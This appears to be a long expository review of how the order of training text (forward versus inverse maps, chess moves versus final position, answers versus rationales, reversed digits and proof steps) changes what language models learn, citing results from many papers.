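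The theorem also implies that a time-limited model cannot be both accurate and consistent on such data. A consistent model would give the pair of X and f(X) the same probability in either order. But if a time-limited model can predict in both orders and fits the forward direction almost perfectly, its forward probability for at least one pair must be far higher than its backward probability. For primes, this would be like a model that can multiply any two primes but cannot use that ability to find the two primes that made a given product.

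No one has proved that one-way permutations exist, although much of cryptography relies on similar assumptions. The theorem also describes what happens as n grows without limit, but any real network has a fixed size. Finzi and colleagues suggest that finer distinctions may matter more in machine learning, such as the difference between what a network can compute in a fixed number of layers and what it can compute by writing out intermediate steps.

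### Undoing a cellular automaton

To test the two orders on a trained model, they used a cellular automaton called rule 30. It acts on a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, with the ends joined in a ring. At each step, every cell takes the value of its left neighbor, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbor is 1. For example, the row 0 0 1 0 0 becomes 0 1 1 1 0.

The researchers trained transformers to predict a random starting row and the row eight steps later, in that order and in reverse. They repeated this for rows of different lengths. The model's loss reached the ideal in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse.

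This result is cleaner than the one for primes, where the forward model also fell well short of the ideal. The researchers chose rule 30 partly because a transformer can compute it. They showed this by writing one step of the rule in RASP-L, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.

The test is less convincing as an example of a one-way function. Finzi and colleagues cite a belief that rule 30 is one-way, but a short program can undo it when the whole row is visible. The program tries values for two neighboring cells of the earlier row. The rule then determines the cell to their left, then the next one, and so on around the ring. If the values match the starting pair after a full circuit, the program has found a possible earlier row. It needs to try only four pairs for each row it undoes.

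For the row 0 1 1 1 0, this method finds two possible earlier rows, 0 0 1 0 0 and 1 0 0 1 1. Rule 30 is therefore not a permutation either, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. A gap could still appear. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the gap comes from the difficulty of the computation and does not require a one-to-one function.

The reverse gap for rule 30 thus comes from what the transformer failed to learn, and we don't need cryptographic hardness to explain it. The model may have to undo most of the eight steps within its fixed number of layers to predict even the first cell of the starting row.

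In a related experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 for four steps to rows of 32 cells, hid up to five cells of the starting row, and trained models to predict the result from the remaining cells. Each hidden cell adds one bit of unavoidable uncertainty, so with five hidden cells the ideal loss is five bits. The models reached the ideal loss in every case, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

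This growth fits a simple strategy of trying every combination of hidden cells and discarding those that conflict with each new cell of the result. The program that generated the data never had to do this, because it started with the complete row. The models learned to infer the missing inputs because doing so lowered their loss.

Putting results first rewards a model for learning the inverse function, but the model learns only the part it can compute. Five hidden cells have 32 possible combinations, while twenty would have more than a million.

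## A final chess position before the moves that led to it

When the primes came after their product, the backward model learned to divide but almost nothing about factoring. Other inverse maps are hard too, but less extreme, and a model can partly learn to compute them. The inverted order might then teach a model more than the natural order does, even though the model predicts the text less well. Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess, writing the same games both as the moves followed by the final position and as the final position followed by the moves.

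Chess players record moves in a short notation, in which "e4,e5;Nf3,Nc6" means that each side moved a pawn two squares and then brought out a knight. Another notation, FEN, describes a position in one line by listing the pieces on each row of the board. A program can easily get from the moves to the position by playing the moves in order.

The other direction is ambiguous. In this example, each side could have moved its knight before its pawn, so four different games of two moves each lead to the same arrangement of pieces. After forty moves, an enormous number of games could have led to the same position. But a position contains clues about its history. A missing pawn implies a capture or a promotion, and a white king on g1 beside a rook on f1 suggests castling. A model that has learned how people play can use these clues to guess the moves well, though not with certainty.

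### The length of the best program

Loss measures only what a model still fails to predict, so it cannot show which order the model learned more from. Finzi and colleagues therefore also estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power extracts from data. The definition uses a two-part code, which describes a dataset with a program and the information that the program could not predict.

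As in the theorem on one-way permutations, the program must be able to score and generate data within a time limit T. The best program for a dataset X, written P*, is the program P with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. The epiplexity, S_T(X), is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the value of the second term for P*.

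On a list of random single-digit multiplications, a program that treats both digits of each product as random has 6.64 bits more surprise per expression than one that can multiply. If the ability to multiply makes the program 500 bits longer, the shorter program gives the smaller total for a list of 50 expressions, because multiplying would save only 332 bits. For a list of 100, multiplying would save 664 bits, so the longer program gives the smaller total and the epiplexity is 500 bits higher.

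Pure noise has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign equal probability to every outcome. An endlessly repeated pattern has little of either. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator counts as noise, even though a short program produced it, because no fast program can find the pattern.

The time limit can change the answer. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation if it had unlimited time, but strong play within realistic limits seems to need a much longer program. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a simple learning algorithm, but its trained networks have tens of millions of parameters.

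### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train transformers and estimate how many bits it would take to describe each trained network. They do this by describing the training process, because counting the bits in the parameters would greatly overstate the number for a large network that had learned very little.

The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This is the model's loss on each training token just before it trains on that token, minus the final model's loss, summed over all the tokens. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits to 2 over a million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is a million bits. On noise the loss never falls, and on a simple pattern it falls almost immediately, so both areas are small. The estimate is not rigorous because it subtracts one upper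 bound from another, and the result need not be a bound on anything.

For the chess experiment, they used a stricter method that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Requential Coding*. It needs two networks, a teacher and a student:

1. The teacher trains on real games.
2. The student generates numbered batches of text from its own current probabilities.
3. The teacher selects one batch, using a rule that makes the selected text follow the teacher's probabilities.
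4. The student trains on the selected batch, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the student's starting parameters and the same random seed can regenerate the batches, so a list of the selected numbers is enough to rebuild the trained student. The list's length in bits is the estimate of epiplexity. Each selection takes about as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.

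Suppose the teacher gives heads and tails equal probability, while the student gives heads three quarters and tails one quarter. Recording one toss with the student's probabilities takes 1.21 bits on average. One bit comes from the randomness of the coin, and the other 0.21 comes from the difference between the two networks' probabilities. The list of selections needs only the 0.21 bits. In practice, the researchers sample directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, because finding a suitable batch among the student's own batches would take far too long.

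They repeat the measurement for networks of different sizes and, for each compute budget, keep the combination of network size and training length that gives the shortest total code. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and scoring a dataset of M tokens takes another 2NM. For the largest chess networks, with 160 million parameters and 5 billion tokens each for training and scoring, the total is about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

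The estimates are sensible when datasets differ a lot. Qiu and colleagues used 5 billion tokens of each type of data and measured very little structure in random strings or simple repetition, more in images and the most in text. Finzi and colleagues placed chess games between web text and small images. In all three datasets, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

### Moves first or board first

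The games came from Lichess, a free chess site. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters and read the text one character at a time. At larger compute budgets, the board-first order had higher time-bounded entropy, meaning it was harder to predict, and higher epiplexity. At small budgets, the two orders gave the same results. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a model with a small budget can learn only surface statistics that both orders share, such as which characters tend to follow one another.

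Judged by loss alone, board-first would be the worse format. To see whether the additional structure was useful, the researchers took one model trained on each order, both with 10 million parameters and 24 layers, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 50,000 examples of a new task.

One task was to solve Lichess puzzles rated above 2000, which are hard for most players. The model received a sequence of moves and had to continue with the best ones. The other task was to judge who stood better in a given position by choosing one of nine ranges for its score from Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The middle range covered positions within half a pawn of equality, and the two outer ranges started at an advantage of eight pawns.

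Both models solved about the same share of the puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly more accurate at judging positions. (The accuracies appear only in a chart.) Finzi and colleagues think a model has to represent the board in more detail to work out the moves that led to a position, and that it can reuse that representation to judge who is ahead.

The format of the tasks offers a simpler explanation. Each example in the judging task is a position, a vertical bar and the correct range. The board-first model had already trained on billions of characters of text in which a position came first and the rest depended on it. The moves-first model had seen positions only at the end of a text, so it had never needed to use a complete position to predict anything else and had to learn this from the 50,000 examples. The puzzles are sequences of moves without a position in front, which is closer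 to the moves-first format, and the board-first model had no advantage on them.

Familiarity with the format could therefore produce this pattern even if neither model had learned more about chess than the other. The puzzle result might also count in favor of the board-first model, since that model did equally well in a format less familiar to it. Repeating the judging task with the game's moves as input, instead of the position, could separate the two explanations. If the board-first model still did better, familiarity could not be the reason.

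### Predicting from incomplete information

A board-first model has to predict moves that the players already knew when they reached the final position. Similarly, the reader of a murder mystery tries to guess a culprit the author already knew. Finzi and colleagues study a general version, in which a program starts with some information Z, prints part of it and then prints a result computed from all of it. The program can produce this text easily, but predicting the result requires inferring the part of Z that was not printed.

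In one case, their experiment with hidden cells in rule 30, measured epiplexity rose as they hid more cells. The computation needed grew exponentially in that case, but they also designed a second one in which a method that needs far less computation works.

The second case uses Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. For each text, a program creates a random table with a row for each of eight symbols. Each row gives the probabilities of the symbols that can come next. The program then generates 512 symbols, drawing each new one from the current symbol's row. The researchers removed the same rows from every table before showing it to the model.

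The model can use the row for the current symbol directly if it is present, but otherwise has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence so far. If D followed seven of the ten earlier Cs, it is likely to follow the next C. The generating program never counts like this, because it always has the full table.

Small three-layer transformers learned both methods. Their final loss matched the best that a predictor could achieve by using the table where possible and counting elsewhere. They first learned to use the table and later learned to count. Measured epiplexity was higher with one to seven rows missing than with the table complete or entirely absent, since a model needs only lookup in the first of those cases and only counting in the second. Hiding more information therefore does not always lead a model to learn more.

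Neither experiment changes the order of a text, so both support the chess result only indirectly. But they show that a model can learn a useful method that played no part in producing its training data. The researchers think it likely, but have not proved, that the best predictor of some data can be arbitrarily longer than the program that generated the data, even if the predictor has more time to run.

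The effect is not limited to models that predict from left to right. To generate a text, a program can choose one value of Z and work forward. To calculate the text's exact probability, it has to consider every value of Z that could have led to it:

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x | z), summed over all z

When Z has many possible values, summing over all of them takes too much computation, so a model trained to give real texts high probability benefits from learning which values are plausible. Some models have a separate part for this, such as the encoder in a variational autoencoder, a network trained to infer Z from the data. The model can generate data without the encoder.

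### Whether higher epiplexity means more learning

The formal definition of epiplexity gives almost no reason to expect a difference between the two chess formats. A program that can score and generate games with the moves first can also handle games with the board first. To score a board-first text, it can swap the two parts and score the result. To generate one, it can choose the moves, work out the final position and print that position first. The swap adds only a few instructions and very little time, so the shortest total description is nearly the same for both formats.

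The measured difference arises because the transformers had to predict each character from the characters to its left and could not first swap the moves and the final position. Finzi and colleagues list the use of a single architecture as a source of error in their estimates and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but when text orders are compared, this restriction accounts for nearly the whole effect. (The theorem on one-way permutations is different because it uses separate programs for the two parts of the text.) The chess result therefore applies to learners that read from left to right, and does not mean that the board-first games contain more structure for every kind of learner.

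The estimate also depends on how efficiently the network learns. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks reached the same loss with a shorter code, even though they have more parameters. Forgetting never shortens the code, because each training step can only add to it. If students learn board-first games less efficiently, or forget things they learned early, their measured epiplexity could be higher without any additional structure in the final network. The judging task is the main evidence that the structure was real, which makes the problem with its format more serious.

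Even real structure may not help with a particular task. Finzi and colleagues warn about this, and their puzzle result is an example, because higher epiplexity brought no gain in accuracy. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reports a related problem with a different approximation of epiplexity, based on how a model's internal representation spreads its variance. In its counterexample, spreading the variance more evenly does not make the representation more useful for a later task.

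Other researchers have started to use the measure, but independent evidence on text order is still lacking. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the loss-curve estimate to small experiments in which models train on problems they generate. Qiu and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, use their stricter method to compare kinds of data. Neither repeats the chess comparison, which covers only one game and tests later tasks at only one model size.

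More compute can also reduce epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of cells after 64 steps of another cellular automaton, rule 54. Networks that predicted the final row directly had to learn many regularities, such as how moving patterns behave when they collide. At first, their epiplexity rose with compute. Above a certain amount of compute, networks that wrote out every fourth row before the last became the better choice. Measured epiplexity then dropped abruptly, probably because those networks had learned the short rule and could apply it repeatedly.

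*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which adapts the measure to markets, makes a similar point about information a learner already has. Simulated price histories can contain a lot of structure for a model that has to discover how the simulator works, but most of that structure may disappear if the model receives the simulator's code.

Finzi and colleagues expect that, at any realistic budget, more compute will reveal more structure in natural data. Chess may follow that pattern, but with unlimited compute a left-to-right model could calculate the board-first probabilities by brute force, using only a good moves-first model and a short program that adds up the probabilities of all games ending in the given position. The advantage in epiplexity would then almost vanish, as it did at the smallest budgets. The largest networks in the experiment had 160 million parameters, so it is unclear how the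 gap changes at the scale of current language models.

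## Answers before the reasoning

In the chess experiment, the final position came before the moves that led to it. A worked exercise has a similar order if its answer comes before its working. A written explanation that accompanies an answer, such as the working, is called a rationale. Developers who train a model on questions, answers and rationales can put the rationale before or after the answer.

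The order changes which conditional distributions the model learns, although, as before, it does not change a perfect predictor's total loss. Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the rationale. An answer-first model learns p(A | Q), the probability of each answer given only the question, and then p(R | Q, A). A rationale-first model learns p(R | Q) and then p(A | Q, R). It has to write a rationale before it can answer, and its answer may depend on which rationale it writes.

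The order also affects how much computation the model can do before it answers. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 + 9. A rationale-first model can write down 408, read it back and add 9. An answer-first model has to do both steps in a single pass through its layers, and nothing it writes afterwards can help. Training on the later words can still improve the model's answers, though, because it uses the same weights to predict both.

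### Commonsense questions in both orders

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) compared the two orders. In distillation, a small student model trains on text that a larger teacher model wrote. Here the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote a short rationale for each training question. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, all with about 2 billion parameters or fewer.

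The questions came from three multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options), OpenBookQA (elementary science, four options) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities, two options). Some students learned to write the rationale and then the label, which is the letter of the correct option. Others learned to write the label and then the rationale, and others learned to write only the label. In a test, an answer-first student can stop after the label.

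GPT-2 had these accuracies, in percent:

| Training text after the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Rationale, then label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| Label, then 15 key words | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
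| Label, then 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

The answer-first order was better for all three students on all three datasets, by 3.3 points on average. The smallest gap, GPT-2's on OpenBookQA, is about three of the 500 test questions and could easily be chance, but all nine differences are in the same direction.

One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could probably pitch a baseball faster, and its rationale is that bodybuilders tend to be stronger. Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words within each rationale and retrained the student models. Their printed example of a shuffled rationale is almost exactly the original in reverse. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 34.6% when the rationale came before the label, but only from 70.9% to 69.6% when it came after.

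Part of that collapse probably came from outputs that gave no answer. GPT-2 scored 32.9% on QuaRel, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its outputs must have lacked a usable label, unless it systematically chose the wrong option. A rationale-first student writes its rationale before the label, so if it has learned to write scrambled text, it has to produce the answer after that text.

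The researchers saw this when they replaced random words in the rationales with a mask marker. With most words masked, rationale-first students often printed marker after marker until they ran out of room. Masking up to about 20% of the words did little harm in either order. At 60%, the rationale-first students did worse than students trained on labels alone, while the answer-first students still did somewhat better. At higher rates, the answer-first students lost that advantage but never did worse than the label-only students.

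### Which words the students learned from

Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out which words in the rationales mattered. This method brings the words in gradually from a blank input and adds up each word's effect on the predicted label. Rationales averaged 36 tokens, and they kept the 15 with the largest effects from each. Student models trained on the label followed by these tokens did about as well as those trained with full rationales, even when the tokens were out of order. For the baseball question, the words they kept included "strength", "throw", "baseball" and "faster".

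Words that paid annotators chose as important helped less, bringing GPT-2 to 67.1% on QuaRel. The 15 words closest in meaning to the answer, by a standard measure of how similarly people use words, gave almost no gain. A useful word apparently has to connect the particular question to its answer. "Strength" connects a bodybuilder to a fast pitch, but a synonym for "bodybuilder" does not.

Another possibility was that the rationales helped only by giving the model more tokens to compute over. The researchers tested this by putting meaningless placeholder tokens before the label. GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 of them but never matched its score with real rationales.

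They also looked at how early in the network the answer appeared in three versions of GPT-2, using only test questions that all three answered correctly. They used the tuned lens, which converts the network's state at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. In 80% of those cases, the answer-first version gave the correct label a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards. The rationale-first version did so only from layer 39, and the label-only version from layer 44.

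These results suggest that the answer-first students learned links between a question and a few relevant concepts rather than a procedure for reasoning. A network can better predict "strength" after the label if it already represents strength as relevant when it reads the question. It can use the same representation to choose the label. This would explain why the order of the words hardly mattered, although Wadhwa and colleagues say they have not fully worked out the mechanism.

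Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, separated the answer from the rationale more completely. They added a classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal state at the end of the question, before any rationale. The same network also predicted a teacher's rationales, but only during training. Compared with training the classifier alone, this raised the average score on seven language-understanding tasks by a relative 0.65% to 5.47%, depending on the model.

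The rationales had to match their questions to help. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 87.5 with matching rationales, 86.0 with none and 82.5 with rationales taken from other questions. Xu and colleagues ran each setting only once, but together with the shuffled-word results, these scores suggest that a student model can learn from a matching rationale even when its words are out of order, while a rationale from another question can be worse than none.

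### Arithmetic, mathematics and code

A commonsense question may need only one such link. A long calculation needs many steps, each using the result of the one before, so working written before the answer should matter more there. (The order of the steps within the working is a separate matter.)

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of question. The researchers added the remark "I think the answer is X" to questions that the language model Tulu could otherwise answer correctly, and counted how often it adopted the suggestion. On arithmetic, reasoning before answering cut the rate from 79% to 19% at one stage of the model's training and from 90% to 1% at another. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 88% to 63% and from 96% to 65%. A model can check a suggested sum by working it out, but a question about a fact may leave it little to work out.

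Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to solve mathematics problems with the answer either before or after the working. When the answer had to come first, Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, lost up to 67% of its accuracy and solved only about 23% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The experiment changed the prompt but not the training, so some of this loss may come from an unfamiliar format, and a model trained on answer-first mathematics might lose less.

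They also tested LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens in any order. Its relative loss stayed below 15%, because it could leave the answer blank and write some of the working below it first. It settled the answer after about 10 of 256 steps on simple sums and after about 203 on expressions such as (X − Y × Z) × W, though it still got nearly all of those expressions wrong.

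The freedom to fill in tokens in any order can also lower a model's accuracy. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA-8B on competition problems with 512 tokens of space. The answer appeared after the working, but in 73.9% of responses the model had settled on it before filling in half of the working. Making the model fill in tokens roughly from left to right raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. With 1,024 tokens the gain was only 0.4 points, so much of the benefit at 512 may have come from better use of limited space.

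A more controlled experiment changed only the timing of the answer. Yeom and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into four-option questions and kept the model from filling in the option letter until about halfway through. For comparison, they delayed one word of the working that the model would otherwise have filled in just as early. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy in all three models, by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 points. This is good evidence that filling in the answer after more of the working can improve accuracy, at least in a format with a space reserved for the answer.

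Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for code. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, they trained models on both orders and found that writing the code first and explaining it afterwards was 9.86% better in relative terms. According to their plain-language summary, reasoning first did not significantly improve the code.

This is consistent with the argument about serial steps, because a program is much longer than an option letter. A model writes it over many tokens, and each line can build on the lines above, so the code itself contains some of the reasoning. Yeom and colleagues make a similar point about diffusion models. Working from left to right gave no measurable benefit on two programming tests, where the reasoning and the answer are hard to separate. Answering first should do the most harm when a long calculation ends in a short answer.

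### Reasoning written from a known answer

A rationale can come first in the text even when it was written after the answer was known. In the commonsense experiments, the teacher was given the correct label before it wrote the rationale, so the answer preceded the rationale in production in every condition, and only the text order changed. The rationale for the baseball question even begins "The answer is B because", so a student that learns to write it before the label still states an answer before giving any reason. The comparison may therefore underestimate the value of reasoning written without knowing the answer.

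In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the order of the text fixed and changed the order in which it was produced. Qwen3-8B wrote one set of solutions to 935 mathematics problems when given only the problems, and another when also given the correct answers and a request for reasoning that arrived at them. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers and trained a copy of the model on each set.

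On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On harder problems from the AIME, a mathematics olympiad qualifier, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second 44.4%. The two copies did not differ on the easiest MATH-500 problems or on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science similar to those Wadhwa and colleagues used.

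The solutions written from a known answer were shorter, but length was not the cause. When Lee and colleagues cut the other solutions to the same length, the model trained on them still scored 95.0%. The position of the answer was a clearer sign of trouble. It appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the solutions written from a known answer, compared with 26.6% of the others. After adjusting for problem difficulty, the early-answer solutions were also more harmful as training data, by 16.9 points.

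Seeing the answer did little harm by itself. With the answer still visible, an instruction to derive the result before stating it raised the trained model's score to 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions raised it to 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the damage came from asking the model to argue towards a given answer. The trained model then had to solve new problems without one, and on 7.4% of them it reached its length limit before giving an answer, compared with 0.4% for the other copy.

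Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe the mismatch using conditional probabilities. The writer draws its reasoning R from p(R | Q, A), given both the question Q and the answer A, but the student will have to draw from p(R | Q), given only the question. The researchers measured how much each word of the reasoning depended on the answer by comparing the model's uncertainty about the next word with and without the answer.

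Telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words that the reasoning shared with the answer, but made the reasoning depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues think this happens because a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. They got better results by having the writer draft an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", before the full reasoning. After further training to make those outlines reliable, this method beat the instructions to hide the answer by up to 10 points.

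### Whether the rationale guided the answer

People often read a model's rationale to find out why it gave its answer. A rationale is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. When an autoregressive model answers first, the rationale arguably cannot have guided the answer, because the model had not yet written it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument about prompts that demand the conclusion first.

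The argument is sound for models that write from left to right, cannot revise, and do no hidden reasoning before the visible text. But it concerns only the written words. The network may have compared the two men's strength internally before answering and then described that comparison accurately. So a rationale written after the answer can be a true report, though the answer is no evidence that it is.

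Putting a rationale before the answer doesn't make it faithful either. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) built training data for a model whose reasoning would merely justify a fixed answer. It took ordinary examples of reasoning followed by an answer and inserted the correct answer into each question. The reasoning stayed the same, word for word, so reading it would not reveal whether the answer had already been available.

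One way to test a rationale-first model is to interrupt it. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* as part of an audit of medical distillation. They trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, and tested it on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers.

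The model's reasoning got worse after distillation. Another language model checked each step for factual errors, with instructions to ignore tone. Among the steps it gave a verdict on, the share with errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, although the teacher's rate was 17.3%. In a blinded check of 150 steps, a clinical expert also found more errors after distillation (40.7%) than before (27.4%). Even where both versions chose the correct option, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so keeping only correct answers would not remove the problem.

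The distilled model might have been choosing an answer at once and then inventing support for it. To check, Jiang and colleagues let each model write its full reasoning and final answer. They then cut the reasoning off at successive points, starting before the first step, added the words "The answer is (" and read the probability the model gave each of the four options. If the model had chosen its final answer before reasoning, that option should have had a high probability from the start and kept it.

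| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average step at which that answer took a lasting, clear lead | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability of that answer during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Steps that correct or retract something | 6.8% | 8.2% |

All four measures showed that the answer was less settled after distillation, so distillation had not reduced the reasoning's role in choosing it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model was not just choosing an option and then justifying it. That seems to explain correctly why the errors increased. But a probability of 0.64 is still far above the 0.25 of a random guess, and the eventual answer usually took the lead within the first two steps and kept it. In many cases, both before and after distillation, most of the reasoning probably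 came after the answer was nearly decided.

The gain in accuracy is also consistent with the model getting better at choosing among answers it already had. Distillation changed the majority vote from wrong to right on 159 questions, and on 123 of them the correct option had already been the original model's second most common choice. A small shift in probability was enough to fix the answer, but it did not supply the knowledge needed for a rationale full of medical claims.

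The reasoning did not get worse in every case. On ARC-Challenge, a science test with short rationales closely tied to their answers, the error rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6%. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved its accuracy on the medical questions from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of a long rationale unchecked and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style but lacks the expert's knowledge.

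## Sums, proofs and puzzles not written in the order of solving

Some texts include every step of a solution but print the steps in an order that nobody could follow to solve the problem. Addition is the most familiar case. People add from right to left but read the result from left to right. A model that predicts such a text has to produce some steps before the steps they depend on.

This could go wrong in two ways. The model may have to work out too many unwritten steps in one pass through its layers, or the order may let it predict most of the text well without learning the function that the rest requires. A deeper network could help with the first problem, but it would not prevent the second.

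### Adding from the last digit

To add 457 and 368 by hand, a person starts with the ones column, which gives 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. The tens column gives 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so they write 2 and carry 1, and the hundreds column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. A model that writes the answer, 825, from left to right starts with the 8, so it needs the carry from the tens before it has written any digits. Sometimes the first digit also depends on the ones column. In 457 + 348 = 805, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds column gets a carry only because the ones column produces one. With 342 in place of 348, the ones column doesn't carry, and the sum is 799.

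If the text gives the result in reverse, as 528, each digit depends only on the current column and one carry. The text doesn't show the carry, but the model can infer it from the previous column. If that column contains 5 and 4, for example, a result digit of 0 means there was a carry, and a 9 means there wasn't.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) proves that any method that writes the highest digit of a sum first needs all the digits of both numbers from the start. Lee and colleagues then trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. After 10,000 examples, it got 87.18% of sums right in the normal format and 99.97% in the reversed format, which puts the lowest digit of the answer first. With the reversed format, it went from being unable to add after 1,000 training examples to adding almost perfectly after 4,000.

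The reversed sums also had a dollar sign at each end, which the normal ones lacked. Lee and colleagues found that padding numbers with zeros to a fixed length helped in both formats, and that a single symbol could replace the padding, so the dollar signs may account for part of the gap. But in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) padded the numbers in both formats and still found that models needed fewer examples to learn reversed sums.

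The model trained on the reversed format did not learn a fully general rule for adding columns. When Lee and colleagues removed half of all three-digit numbers from the training data, it still got 99.99% of sums right. When they removed every number with a 5 in the ones place, it got only 66% of sums with a 5 there right, compared with 76.7% in the normal format. A person who adds column by column would know how to add a 5 in the ones place after seeing it in the tens place.

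The advantage of reversing can disappear when there are more numbers to add. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a network of nearly the same size on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The network learned faster in the normal format. It learned the thousands digit first and the ones digit last, even when the ones digit came first in the text.

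They attribute this to how much information each input digit gives about the result. A high hundreds digit in one number makes a high thousands digit in the sum more likely, so the model can improve its guess gradually. The ones digits help only when the model uses all four, as with the sums modulo 2 that made some inverse maps hard to learn. The lower digits become easier to learn once the model has some information about the carries. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the model on the thousands digit, it never learned the other three.

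A step that needs few inputs can therefore still be hard to learn from examples. Going from two ones digits to four digits raises the number of possible combinations from 100 to 10,000. The result also suggests that the 87% accuracy on three-digit sums isn't explained by the sums needing more computation than the network can do, because a network with the same number of layers learned longer sums in the normal format when it had more examples.

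### Proofs in the order of discovery

In *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training in Proof Generation*, An, Imani and colleagues (2024) argue that published proofs often have a similar problem. They call an order intuitively sequential if everything that helps to find a step comes before that step. Textbooks usually follow logical order, in which each step follows from the earlier ones. This makes a proof easy to check, but the reason for a step may not be clear until later.

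To show that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive, a textbook might first rewrite it as x² + 4x + 4 + 1, then as (x + 2)² + 1, and then note that squares are never negative. The first step looks arbitrary until the reader reaches the last one. In the intuitively sequential order, the fact about squares comes first. An and colleagues list nine proofs with a delayed insight of this kind among the 57 nontrivial proofs in the first two chapters of a graduate analysis textbook. That is about 16%, although they report 17.3%.

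Their first experiment used 20,000 short proofs in propositional logic, written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Each proof alternates between tactics, which are commands to Lean, and states, which list what remains to prove. They trained the language model Llama-2-7B on the proofs either as written or with the steps in reverse, and tested it on 1,000 other theorems. In reverse, the model has to name the last tactic before writing the state it acts on. The original order did 20% better, judged by whether the tactics proved the theorem, though the paper's abstract gives the improvement as 11%.

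The second experiment used a million multiplications of two four-digit numbers, each with a step-by-step derivation. An and colleagues compared three formats:

- **Steps in order, then the answer.** Models learned the task far more efficiently than in the other formats.
- **Steps in reverse, then the answer.** Models got a small number of test problems right late in training.
- **The answer, then the steps in reverse.** Models got every test problem wrong.

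The pattern was the same for two pretrained models and for one that started from random parameters, so habits learned from ordinary text are not the main cause. The failure when the answer comes first fits the earlier argument about rationales. Reversing the steps adds a separate problem. Models trained on the reversed steps did worse even when the researchers supplied all the correct steps and asked only for the answer.

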